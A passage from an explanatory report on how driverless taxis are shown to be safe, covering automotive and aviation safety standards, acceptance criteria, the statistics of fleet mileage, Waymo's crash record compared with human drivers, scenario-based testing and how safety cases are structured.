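They also compare the designed fallback with the one the car can achieve on a given street. A taxi designed to pull over may find the kerb lined with parked vans and have to stop in the traffic lane. If the evidence supports only a fallback two or more classes below the designed one, the claim is invalid for those conditions until the maker changes the design or excludes those conditions. This would be a useful addition, because an analysis of the wiring would miss the parked vans. However, the proposal is only a suggestion to standards bodies and does not set the thresholds between classes. Half of its authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

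### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

The taxi could also brake needlessly even when every part is working. For example, the perception software might mistakenly classify steam rising from a manhole as a wall. If such errors occurred once every 100,000 km, the fleet would make 500 needless emergency stops a year, and full conformity with ISO 26262 would not prevent any of them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). For example, the software may fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark raincoat at dusk, even though the camera and computer work and the program does what its developers built it to do. This error is more dangerous than the opposite one, detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. The raincoat at dusk is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design.

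Engineers still rate severity, exposure and controllability on the ISO 26262 scales, but they do not derive an ASIL from the ratings, as *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) explains. This makes sense because more careful programming will not help a camera see through glare. Instead of an ASIL, the maker sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that the system must be shown to meet. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class.

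The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. An adult using a lit crossing in dry weather is a known safe scenario. Low sun behind a pedestrian is a known unsafe scenario if tests have shown that it blinds the camera. The maker can then add a radar, make the car slow down, or exclude low sun from the operating conditions. Unknown unsafe scenarios are ones that the car would mishandle and nobody at the company has thought of, perhaps two people carrying a large mirror across the road. Unknown safe scenarios are ones that the car would handle but nobody has considered, so they give the maker no evidence of the car's safety.

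The maker uses analysis, simulation and test driving to find unsafe scenarios, then makes them safe by changing the design or tightening the operating conditions. It cannot show that it has found them all, only argue that few remain undiscovered, for instance because the last million test kilometres revealed far fewer new ones than the million before. That argument holds only for roads and weather like those in the tests.

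Fixing one scenario can also create another. If the engineers make the detector more sensitive so that it detects the raincoat, it will probably mistake steam for walls more often. The *Safety integrity framework* therefore requires the system both to avoid a collision in a given scenario and to avoid unnecessary braking above a comfortable level. A maker that reports only how well its car avoids collisions can make the car look safer than it is.

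### Learned parts, the whole vehicle and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to parts of a road vehicle that use artificial intelligence, mainly machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full ISO standard.) The specification requires the manufacturer to derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, control the data used for training and testing, and monitor the component's performance in service.

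A road-sign example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows why data gets so much attention. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside them, but it may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model can also miss a sign because of how engineers tuned the training. The car might respond to the Chinese sign by recognising that it has left its limits, while the rare sign calls for more data and the tuning problem calls for retraining. A test report that lists all three as "sign not detected" doesn't show which response is needed.

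ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an assurance argument, which *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) treats as another name for a safety case. The paper suggests monitoring whether the argument's claims stay true in service. For example, an indicator might raise an alarm if a detector misses the same person in more than five successive camera frames. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second, in which the taxi covers more than eight metres. But the car has no record of what its detector misses, so someone has to identify the misses afterwards, perhaps by comparing the camera's detections with those of a laser scanner.

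ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated vehicle, so it catches failures that arise from how parts interact. For example, a detector that reliably sees pedestrians at 40 metres and a planner that assumes detection at 60 metres may each meet their own specifications, but a vehicle that combines them can hit a pedestrian.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of people around the vehicle. The maker must respond to each topic or justify leaving it out, but the standard does not prescribe a particular design or a pass mark. It is therefore good at catching omissions, such as a detailed safety case that leaves out who cleans the sensors, but much weaker at catching inadequate responses.

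### Aviation: tracing every line of code

Aircraft software follows a stricter standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It sets five levels of rigour according to how bad a failure would be. At the demanding levels, the developer must trace each system requirement to more detailed requirements and then to the source code, and trace the code back to the requirements. The developer must also remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

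The tests come from the requirements, and the developer then measures how much of the code they exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. At level A, which covers software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, a program might allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning. One test makes both conditions true. Two more tests each make a different condition false and check that the program blocks reverse thrust.

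Coverage is informative here because a programmer has grouped the inputs. The program treats every case of "on the ground, wheels turning" alike, so one test gives good evidence about all of them. If the tests never run some lines, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

A neural network defeats this reasoning while satisfying the rule. Each of its artificial neurons typically computes

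y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values come from the image or from earlier neurons, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The program is a short loop that repeats this sum millions of times. A single photograph will run every line, and it will almost certainly produce both outcomes of the max function, since some sums are positive and others negative. Structural coverage is then complete after one picture.

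A photograph run through a neural network executes the same lines of code even if all the weights are replaced with random numbers and the network no longer recognises anything. Tests that compare the output with the right answer would expose the random network, but for a trained network they give direct evidence only about the pictures used and statistical evidence about similar ones. The code has no separate branch for a pedestrian in a raincoat, so code coverage cannot reveal that this case was never tested.

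Tracing fails for a related reason. The requirement to detect pedestrians can be traced only to the whole file of weights, and no requirement specifies what any one weight should be. Locherer and colleagues call this missing specification a "semantic gap". The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), notes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. So the evidence must cover these too, including how the developer chose and labelled the data, and how well the model performs on inputs it has not seen.

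### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them under human oversight (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

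EASA's Level 3, in which the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time, is the nearest equivalent of the driverless taxi. EASA has only a draft concept paper for this level, dated June 2026, which also extends its guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Aviation authorities are therefore being more cautious than the road authorities, which already approve driverless vehicles.

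EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering association, are jointly writing the matching technical standard, so it has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. They formed their committee in 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning due by the end of June 2027.

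### Process, performance and management systems

A process standard, such as DO-178C or most of ISO 26262, tells the maker how to do the work. The title of the ED-324 draft also includes the words "Process Standard" (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a stopping distance. A management-system standard requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, keep records and correct its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for companies that develop or use AI.

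For the taxi, a process audit might establish that two engineers reviewed every braking requirement. A performance test might show that the car stops for a child-sized dummy in 50 runs out of 50. A management audit might trace how the company handled a complaint about a missed stop sign. Only the test directly checks how the car behaves, but it covers one scene. The two audits give indirect evidence about thousands of scenes. A certificate that mentions only "conformity with international standards" may rest on any of these, so a buyer should find out which.

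Real standards mix the types. ISO 26262 includes numerical targets for hardware, and UL 4600 fits none of the types neatly because its requirements apply to the safety argument.

### How a standard gains legal force

A law can make a voluntary standard binding. More often, it sets a general requirement and treats the standard as one accepted way to meet it. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, authorities presume that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, provided the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Aviation authorities similarly accept DO-178C as a means of compliance. A developer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is as good.

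Even with these arrangements, the law can set requirements before standards exist for meeting them. Locherer and colleagues found no concrete, systematic method that the EU's outside assessors accept for assessing AI-based safety components, although such methods exist for ordinary software.

ISO 26262 gets much of its force from the threat of liability in court. Schildbach, writing in 2018, explained that a German manufacturer could escape liability for a defect by proving that the state of technology at delivery made the defect impossible to detect or avoid, and that experts regarded ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state for functional safety. In the United States, following the industry's best practice would strongly support a manufacturer's defence, although only some states allowed a defence based on the state of technology itself. Carmakers can also write the standard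 into contracts with suppliers, which leaves a small brake supplier little choice but to follow it, whether or not the law requires it.

### How standards go wrong

Safety standards take years to write. ED-324 is in its seventh year and has missed a target within the past six months. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on how to verify such software, came out in June 2026, though the research for it ended in September 2024. Some delay is worthwhile, since a hasty standard can lock in a bad method for a decade. But until a standard is finished, each maker and authority has to improvise, and the technology keeps changing. The reinforcement-learning paper planned for ED-324 is partly an analysis of what the standard will leave out.

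The people who write standards mostly work for the companies that will have to follow them. EUROCAE's AI group has chairs from Airbus and Thales. Thales also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposed rules, along with Amazon, Boeing and the American aviation regulator, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Few outsiders know how these systems are built, so it is hard to see who else could do the work. The danger is more that members settle on what they already do, and leave out a test that one of them would fail, than that they write something false. Public consultation helps a little, but passengers' groups usually lack the time and expertise that companies have to comment on a long technical draft.

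The most common mistake is probably to assume that a system is safe because it conforms to a standard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that, in practice, people presume a vehicle is safe once it goes into series production. Schildbach warns that the failure rates in ISO 26262 are generally not low enough for the public to accept automated vehicles. These rates are targets for the development process, and finished systems usually fail far less often. A maker of automated taxis that only just met the targets would be wrong to cite the standard as proof of safety, because the standard does not require finished systems to do better than the targets.

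ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are less open to this misuse because they require the maker to look for weaknesses in its own system. But neither sets a limit on how many pedestrians the system may miss, so the maker has to propose one and defend it.

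## Setting the safety target and gathering the evidence for it

To propose and defend a limit on harm, the taxi maker needs an acceptance criterion that satisfies the authority, numbers that express it, and evidence that the fleet meets those numbers. Driving on public roads provides only part of the evidence, because the worst crashes are so rare that a safe fleet and a dangerous one can have the same record for years. Makers get the rest from scenarios they simulate or stage on a track.

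### Acceptance criteria in use

The broadest criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk from any hazard. The UN and EU rules require this, and the American driverless taxi company Waymo makes it the top-level goal of its safety case.

A narrower criterion in both the UN rules and British law is the standard of a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 British officials proposed guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, with two ways to apply it. In a reference-driver approach, the maker models how such a driver would respond in a given scene and checks that the car does at least as well. In a behaviour-based approach, the check is on how the car behaves, such as whether it slows down beside a row of parked vans. Waymo has its own reference model, of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict ahead. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), its system avoided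 collisions better than this modelled driver in simulated tests.

British safety law, including the law on railways and nuclear sites, requires companies to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means reducing risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) also lists ALARP among the principles for dealing with residual risk under ISO 21448. Suppose a better radar would cost €1 million across the taxi fleet and prevent injuries valued at €600,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the radar, but ALARP would probably require it, since the cost is less than twice the benefit. ALARP sets no maximum risk, so a dangerous machine that is very expensive to improve could pass unless the regulator also sets one.

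French railways use a simpler rule, that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The taxis would have to be at least as safe as the human-driven taxis already in the city. This rule is easier to meet than the competent-driver test if some of those drivers are tired or speeding, though it gets harder as the existing service improves.

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving asked in 2017 that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. Supporters of early deployment rely on the same idea. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

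Net harm also depends on how much people travel. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that comfortable driverless taxis will increase traffic, so crash deaths might not fall even if each trip is safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates Waymo's case for trips that replace car journeys. If its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. But a taxi ride that replaces a metro journey adds crashes, however much safer the taxi is than a human driver.

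Average safety can also improve while one group becomes worse off. Suppose human drivers would injure 60 people over the distance the fleet covers each year, 10 of them cyclists, and the taxis injure 30, 20 of them cyclists. The fleet passes a net-harm test because total injuries have halved, but injuries to cyclists have doubled, and cyclists don't benefit from the safer ride inside the taxi.

The maker can prevent this by setting a separate target for each group. It might promise at most 5 deaths per billion km, at most half the human rate of injury crashes, and no more injured cyclists or pedestrians per km than human drivers cause. Group targets take longer to test because each group has fewer crashes.

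### How far the fleet must drive

Suppose the fleet drives n km without a death. If its true death rate is r per km and deaths occur independently, the chance of such a record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced no deaths less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate.

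An illustrative human rate is 5 deaths per billion km. To bring the upper limit down to that level, the fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000005 = 600 million km without a death. The 500 taxis cover 50 million km a year, so this takes 12 years, by which time the company will probably have replaced every car.

A 2016 RAND study made the calculation well known. It used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and put the shortest distance that could be enough at 275 million miles (about 442 million km). RAND's general conclusion, as Zipper quotes it, was that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and "sometimes hundreds of billions".

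A fleet safer than human drivers may still fail the test. Taxis that are twice as safe have a 22% chance of driving 600 million km without a death, and taxis that are ten times as safe have a 74% chance. After one death, the upper limit becomes 4.7/n and the required distance grows to about 950 million km, which would take the fleet 19 years to drive.

### Injuries and near misses

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths. If human drivers have one per million km, we would expect the fleet to have 25 in six months at the human rate. Suppose it has 12. The 95% interval for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, which excludes 25, so six months is enough to show that the taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance.

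To draw a conclusion about deaths from this result, the maker has to assume that the taxis' injury crashes are no more likely to be fatal than other drivers' crashes. If the taxis halve the number of injury crashes but each remaining crash is three times as likely to be fatal, deaths rise by half. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that this could happen, for example, because passengers in hired cars wear seat belts less often, so the same collision might hurt them more.

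*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and found evidence that the mix of crashes does differ. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half as large for cars with no driver on board as for human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path were also less common. A language model sorted the reports by crash type, and its errors made the single-vehicle difference look smaller, so that finding is more secure than the one about turning crashes. Because the mix differs, human drivers' ratio of injuries to deaths may not apply to driverless cars, although the smaller share of single-vehicle crashes is probably good news, since many of those are severe when people drive.

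Near misses are more frequent still. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two warning measures on American recordings of ordinary driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The measures were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody reacts. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, distance would rank the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%.

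These results come from human drivers. A computer that reacts in a fifth of a second might follow other cars closely without much danger, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian records no near miss when it narrowly passes one. Near misses are useful for finding problems early, but the maker has to show separately that they predict harm for its own system.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the whole fleet runs the same software throughout. If the company releases new software every month, each version covers only about 4.2 million km. Even if nobody dies in that month, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 720 per billion km, more than 140 times the human rate.

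Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. The concern is realistic. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and the robotics professor Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have been the cause. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly. Its response to the general objection is that it checks every candidate release against acceptance criteria, and that splitting the mileage by version would leave too little data for statistical analysis. It also points out that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown quickly.

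After each change, the maker should have to argue which earlier evidence still applies. Discarding all of it every time would be excessive. New door software gives no reason to discard the fleet's evidence on pedestrian detection, but retraining the perception network does.

The full record is also evidence about the company's release process. If none of 30 releases made the cars clearly more dangerous, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of such releases. This is modest reassurance, and a release that made the cars only slightly worse might never show up in the data.

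### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rates with those of human-driven cars in the same areas, excluding freeways, using police records and traffic estimates for the human figures. It weights those figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

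On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of 1,020). They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

An independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of each crash report and counted only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

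The table shows both comparisons by crash type. The intervals for Waymo's injury crashes are calculated from its published counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark. The last column gives the IIHS results, whose categories only roughly match Waymo's.

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected at human rate | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference (95% interval) | Difference in police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (95% interval) |
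|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% (−98 to −94) | −61% (−74 to −41) |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% (−58 to −36) | −70% (−81 to −53) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% (−97 to −84) | −76% (−97 to +69) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% (−100 to −90) | −85% (−94 to −60) |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% (−91 to −69) | −77% (−88 to −55) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% (−94 to −74) | +19% (−62 to +269) |
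| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% (−92 to −63) | −60% (−94 to +181) |

The cyclist row shows how slowly evidence about one group accumulates. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes, so their data are consistent with either a large improvement or a crash rate more than three times that of human drivers. Companies must report even very minor contact with cyclists, which may have raised the rate they measured. Waymo's longer record points clearly to an improvement, but only for injury crashes.

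Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in injuries. In most of them, another driver seems to have run into the Waymo car. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the interval for the second figure just includes no difference. Jang looked at rear-end crashes of driverless cars generally and found no sign that abrupt braking by those cars provoked them.

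### Disputes over the benchmark

The most common criticism is that the average driver is too easy to beat. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, also makes this criticism. Teoh and colleagues write that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

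Waymo's cars have also been compared with the newest human-driven cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, they had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo says it has no public data on ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of crash types, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared driverless taxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Only a very strict benchmark would reverse the result. If removing drunk and distracted drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

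Liu objects that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. This is a strong argument against using a national average, but a weaker one against Waymo's local benchmark, which leaves out freeways. Some mismatch in speed limits may remain. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but they had no data on mileage by speed limit to correct for the difference.

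The local weighting also has a large effect. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 for human drivers there. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's concentrates on the dense streets its cars use. The weighting makes sense because dense streets have more crashes, but the 90% reduction Waymo reports for the city depends heavily on it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the IIHS figure.

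Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of human drivers' more serious crashes but 28% of driverless cars'. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures are convincing because they show the same 82% reduction.

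It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. By his calculation, this is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But he counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national average counts each death once, however many cars were involved. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or nearly three times in 127 million miles. Two crashes are too few to settle the question on either calculation. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that it will need about 2 billion.

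Waymo's latest total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applied to a record without deaths. With two fatal crashes, the same method would require about 580 million miles.

Liu also told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo points to the crash and location files it publishes. The IIHS study has since partly addressed his objection, although it still uses Waymo's mileage figures. The lack of data is more serious for other companies, which do not publish comparable mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no standard way to compare their safety claims. An authority that wants to use crash rates as an acceptance criterion should therefore make mileage reporting a condition of approval.

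Crash data from deployment becomes available only after the first launch, so even a perfect record could not inform the decision to launch. Waymo says that its crash statistics do not establish whether a release is safe enough, and that it judges this beforehand through its safety case.

### Testing by scenario

Before launch, the maker has to create situations that the fleet would otherwise take years to encounter. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander describe these scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, for example "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives ranges and probabilities, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a distance of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

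Small changes in the values can decide the outcome. If the taxi takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops from 48 km/h in just under 18 metres, in time to avoid a pedestrian 18 metres ahead. If it starts at 50 km/h, it is still moving at about 14 km/h when it hits the pedestrian. Engineers look for the boundary between stopping in time and hitting the pedestrian because it shows how much the taxi must slow down beside parked vans.

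Scenarios come from hazard analysis, crash reports, traffic recordings and the company's own test drives. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Past crashes make good tests because they really happened, but they contain only the mistakes that human drivers make.

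Random sampling from the ranges produces many ordinary scenes and few difficult ones, so search programs change the values step by step towards failure. Hodge and colleagues built a program in which one language model writes a scenario, another criticises it, and a simulator runs the improved version. The program then either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries something new. They report that the program finds more hazards than baseline methods.

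Because a search of this kind seeks out failures, the maker has to weight each result by how often the situation occurs to estimate the failure rate on the road. Suppose the maker tests a car in 10,000 scenes with pedestrians, half of them from a difficult group that makes up 0.1% of real encounters. The car fails in 100 of the 5,000 difficult scenes, or 2%, and in none of the easy ones. The raw failure rate is 1%, but the weighted rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 failures per million encounters.

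The easy scenes contribute more of the uncertainty. By the 3/n rule, a system with no failures in 5,000 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or 600 per million encounters. To bring that limit down to 20 per million, the maker needs 150,000 easy scenes without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but not on a track. The weights come from traffic data and are least reliable for rare situations.

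Makers often report how much their tests cover, but a coverage target is meaningful only if the maker states what it has counted. Coverage might mean that the car has faced every situation on a list at least once. For the ten street features described earlier, with five values each, it might mean that every pair of values from different features has occurred together, which takes a few dozen scenes instead of the 9.8 million needed to test every combination. Or it might mean that the tested situations account for 99% of the distance in the company's driving records. Any of these could appear as "full" or "99%" coverage, and none includes a feature that nobody put on the list.

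### Checking the simulator

A simulator contains models of the car's brakes and tyres, its sensors and the behaviour of other people. The maker checks these models by rerunning simulated tests on a track, as the authority may also require, and comparing measurements such as when the car detected a dummy pedestrian and where it stopped. It can also feed recorded road journeys into the simulator and see whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did. These checks need fresh data, because a simulator will naturally match the runs engineers used to adjust it.

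The comparison also shows how much margin to require in simulation. Suppose that over forty track runs the simulator overestimates the final gap to the pedestrian by 0.2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. In roughly one run in forty, the real gap will be more than a metre smaller than the simulated one, so a cautious maker would count a simulated stop as a pass only if the simulated gap is more than a metre. This margin holds only for conditions like those on the track, so forty dry runs give no basis for trusting the simulator in rain.

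Crude simulators are still useful for finding faults. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a low-fidelity simulation exposed faults in a robot's navigation. Engineers can investigate a failure from a rough simulation and repeat it on a track, but a pass is good evidence only if the simulator is accurate in the respects that matter for that scene.

Authorities have not settled how much accuracy is enough. In *Safety Assurance in CCAM Systems* (2026), the head of approval for automated vehicles at Applus+ IDIADA, a company that assesses vehicles for type approval, says that the UN's method for combining simulation, track and road tests offers only general guidance. The assessor must define criteria for each case, which takes time and makes results hard to repeat or compare. The UN guidance of November 2026, which covers test environments, may help.

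### Overfitting to known tests

Tuning the software to known test scenes, or training it on close copies of them, is called overfitting. The software then performs better on familiar scenes than on new ones of equal difficulty.

Suppose the taxi passes 998 of 1,000 scenes that its engineers have used for months. An assessor draws another 1,000 scenes from the same logical scenarios, with different speeds, distances and clothing, and the taxi passes 960. Failures have risen from 2 to 40, far more than chance would explain. The second pass rate is the better estimate of performance, and the first should not count as evidence.

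The assessor can also change details that should not matter, such as the colour of the parked van. If the car stops for a pedestrian beside a white van but not beside a blue one, it has probably learned to respond to the test scene rather than to pedestrians.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party set up a task force in September 2026 on exchanging information about scenarios. Sharing scenarios would let one maker learn from another's near miss, but makers can also tune their cars for any scenario that is published. An authority could publish the functional scenarios and keep the concrete values secret. Even then, a secret scenario loses some of its value once a maker learns that its car has failed it, so the assessor needs a steady supply of new ones.

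## Writing the safety case

By now the taxi maker has hazard ratings, simulation results, track tests and some driving data. The safety case connects this evidence to the conclusion that 500 driverless taxis are safe enough for this city. The authority, the assessor and the company's managers should be able to see which evidence supports which conclusion, and where that support is weak.

### The procedure

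Much current practice follows six steps that Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 thesis at the University of York. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds a longer procedure around them and illustrates it with an insulin pump.

A safety case begins with a definition of the system and its setting. The top claim for the pump is that it is "adequately safe for routine use", and a document specifies what each term means. The design file identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. For the taxis, the claim might be that cars running software release 30 are safe enough to carry passengers on the city's mapped streets, at up to 60 km/h and without snow. "Safe enough" would mean meeting the acceptance criteria the maker has already chosen.

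Next, the safety case writers list the hazards in a log, perhaps using UL 4600 to catch omissions, and write a claim for each. The pump's log had three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. A claim has to be a statement that can be true or false, so "pedestrian safety" does not qualify. Hawkins treats each claim as a proposal that the rest of the work may overturn, rather than as an assumption.

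The maker then chooses an argument for each claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several types, including comparative and causal arguments. A comparative argument for the taxis might set their crash rate against that of human drivers. A causal argument might trace the events that lead to a collision and show where the car interrupts them. The maker can use the causal argument before launch, when it has too little mileage for the comparison, but the argument fails if it leaves out a step in the sequence.

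Each argument produces narrower claims, and the writers repeat this until a piece of evidence can support each claim directly. The evidence should be specific, such as a dated test report on release 30.

Many companies look for objections only when they review the finished case, by which time changing the design is expensive. Hawkins has the writers look for them after adding each level of claims. Some objections are rebuttals, which give evidence that a claim is false. Others undercut the claim by giving a reason why the evidence does not support it, although the claim may still be true. For the pump, the writers found that the hazard log left out allergic reactions to its materials, which users of earlier pumps had suffered.

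Safety case authors can answer an objection by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding grounds for trusting a document or method, giving the operator a duty, or arranging monitoring in service. One objection may need several answers. Hawkins responds to the worry that the hazard log was still incomplete by adding an argument about how the team compiled it and a way for users to report new hazards.

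Hawkins also separates the arguments about risk, confidence and operation. The risk argument for the taxis should contain only things that help cause or prevent harm, such as the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian. The test engineers' qualifications belong in a confidence argument, and sensor cleaning belongs in an operational one. Mixing the three produces a long document in which the reader loses track of the main risks.

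The writers state any doubt they could not resolve. They might write that they have recorded too few night-time encounters with wheelchair users to estimate how often the car fails to detect one. The authority can then decide whether to accept that doubt, perhaps only for a smaller fleet.

Finally, the company keeps the case current. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that many cases leave their assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to work out what a change affects. If new evidence contradicts a claim, the company may have to restrict or stop the service while it investigates.

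### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing the argument with a different shape for each type of part. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) uses a rectangle for a goal, which is a claim, and a circle for a solution, which is a reference to evidence. A parallelogram is used for a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it. Other shapes are used for context (such as a definition of "night"), assumptions and justifications.

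Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the argument for it is unfinished, so readers can quickly find the parts that need work.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard and has only the three elements in its name. Definitions go in text attached to the claim. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "argue by considering safety of subsystems" as an example of an argument.

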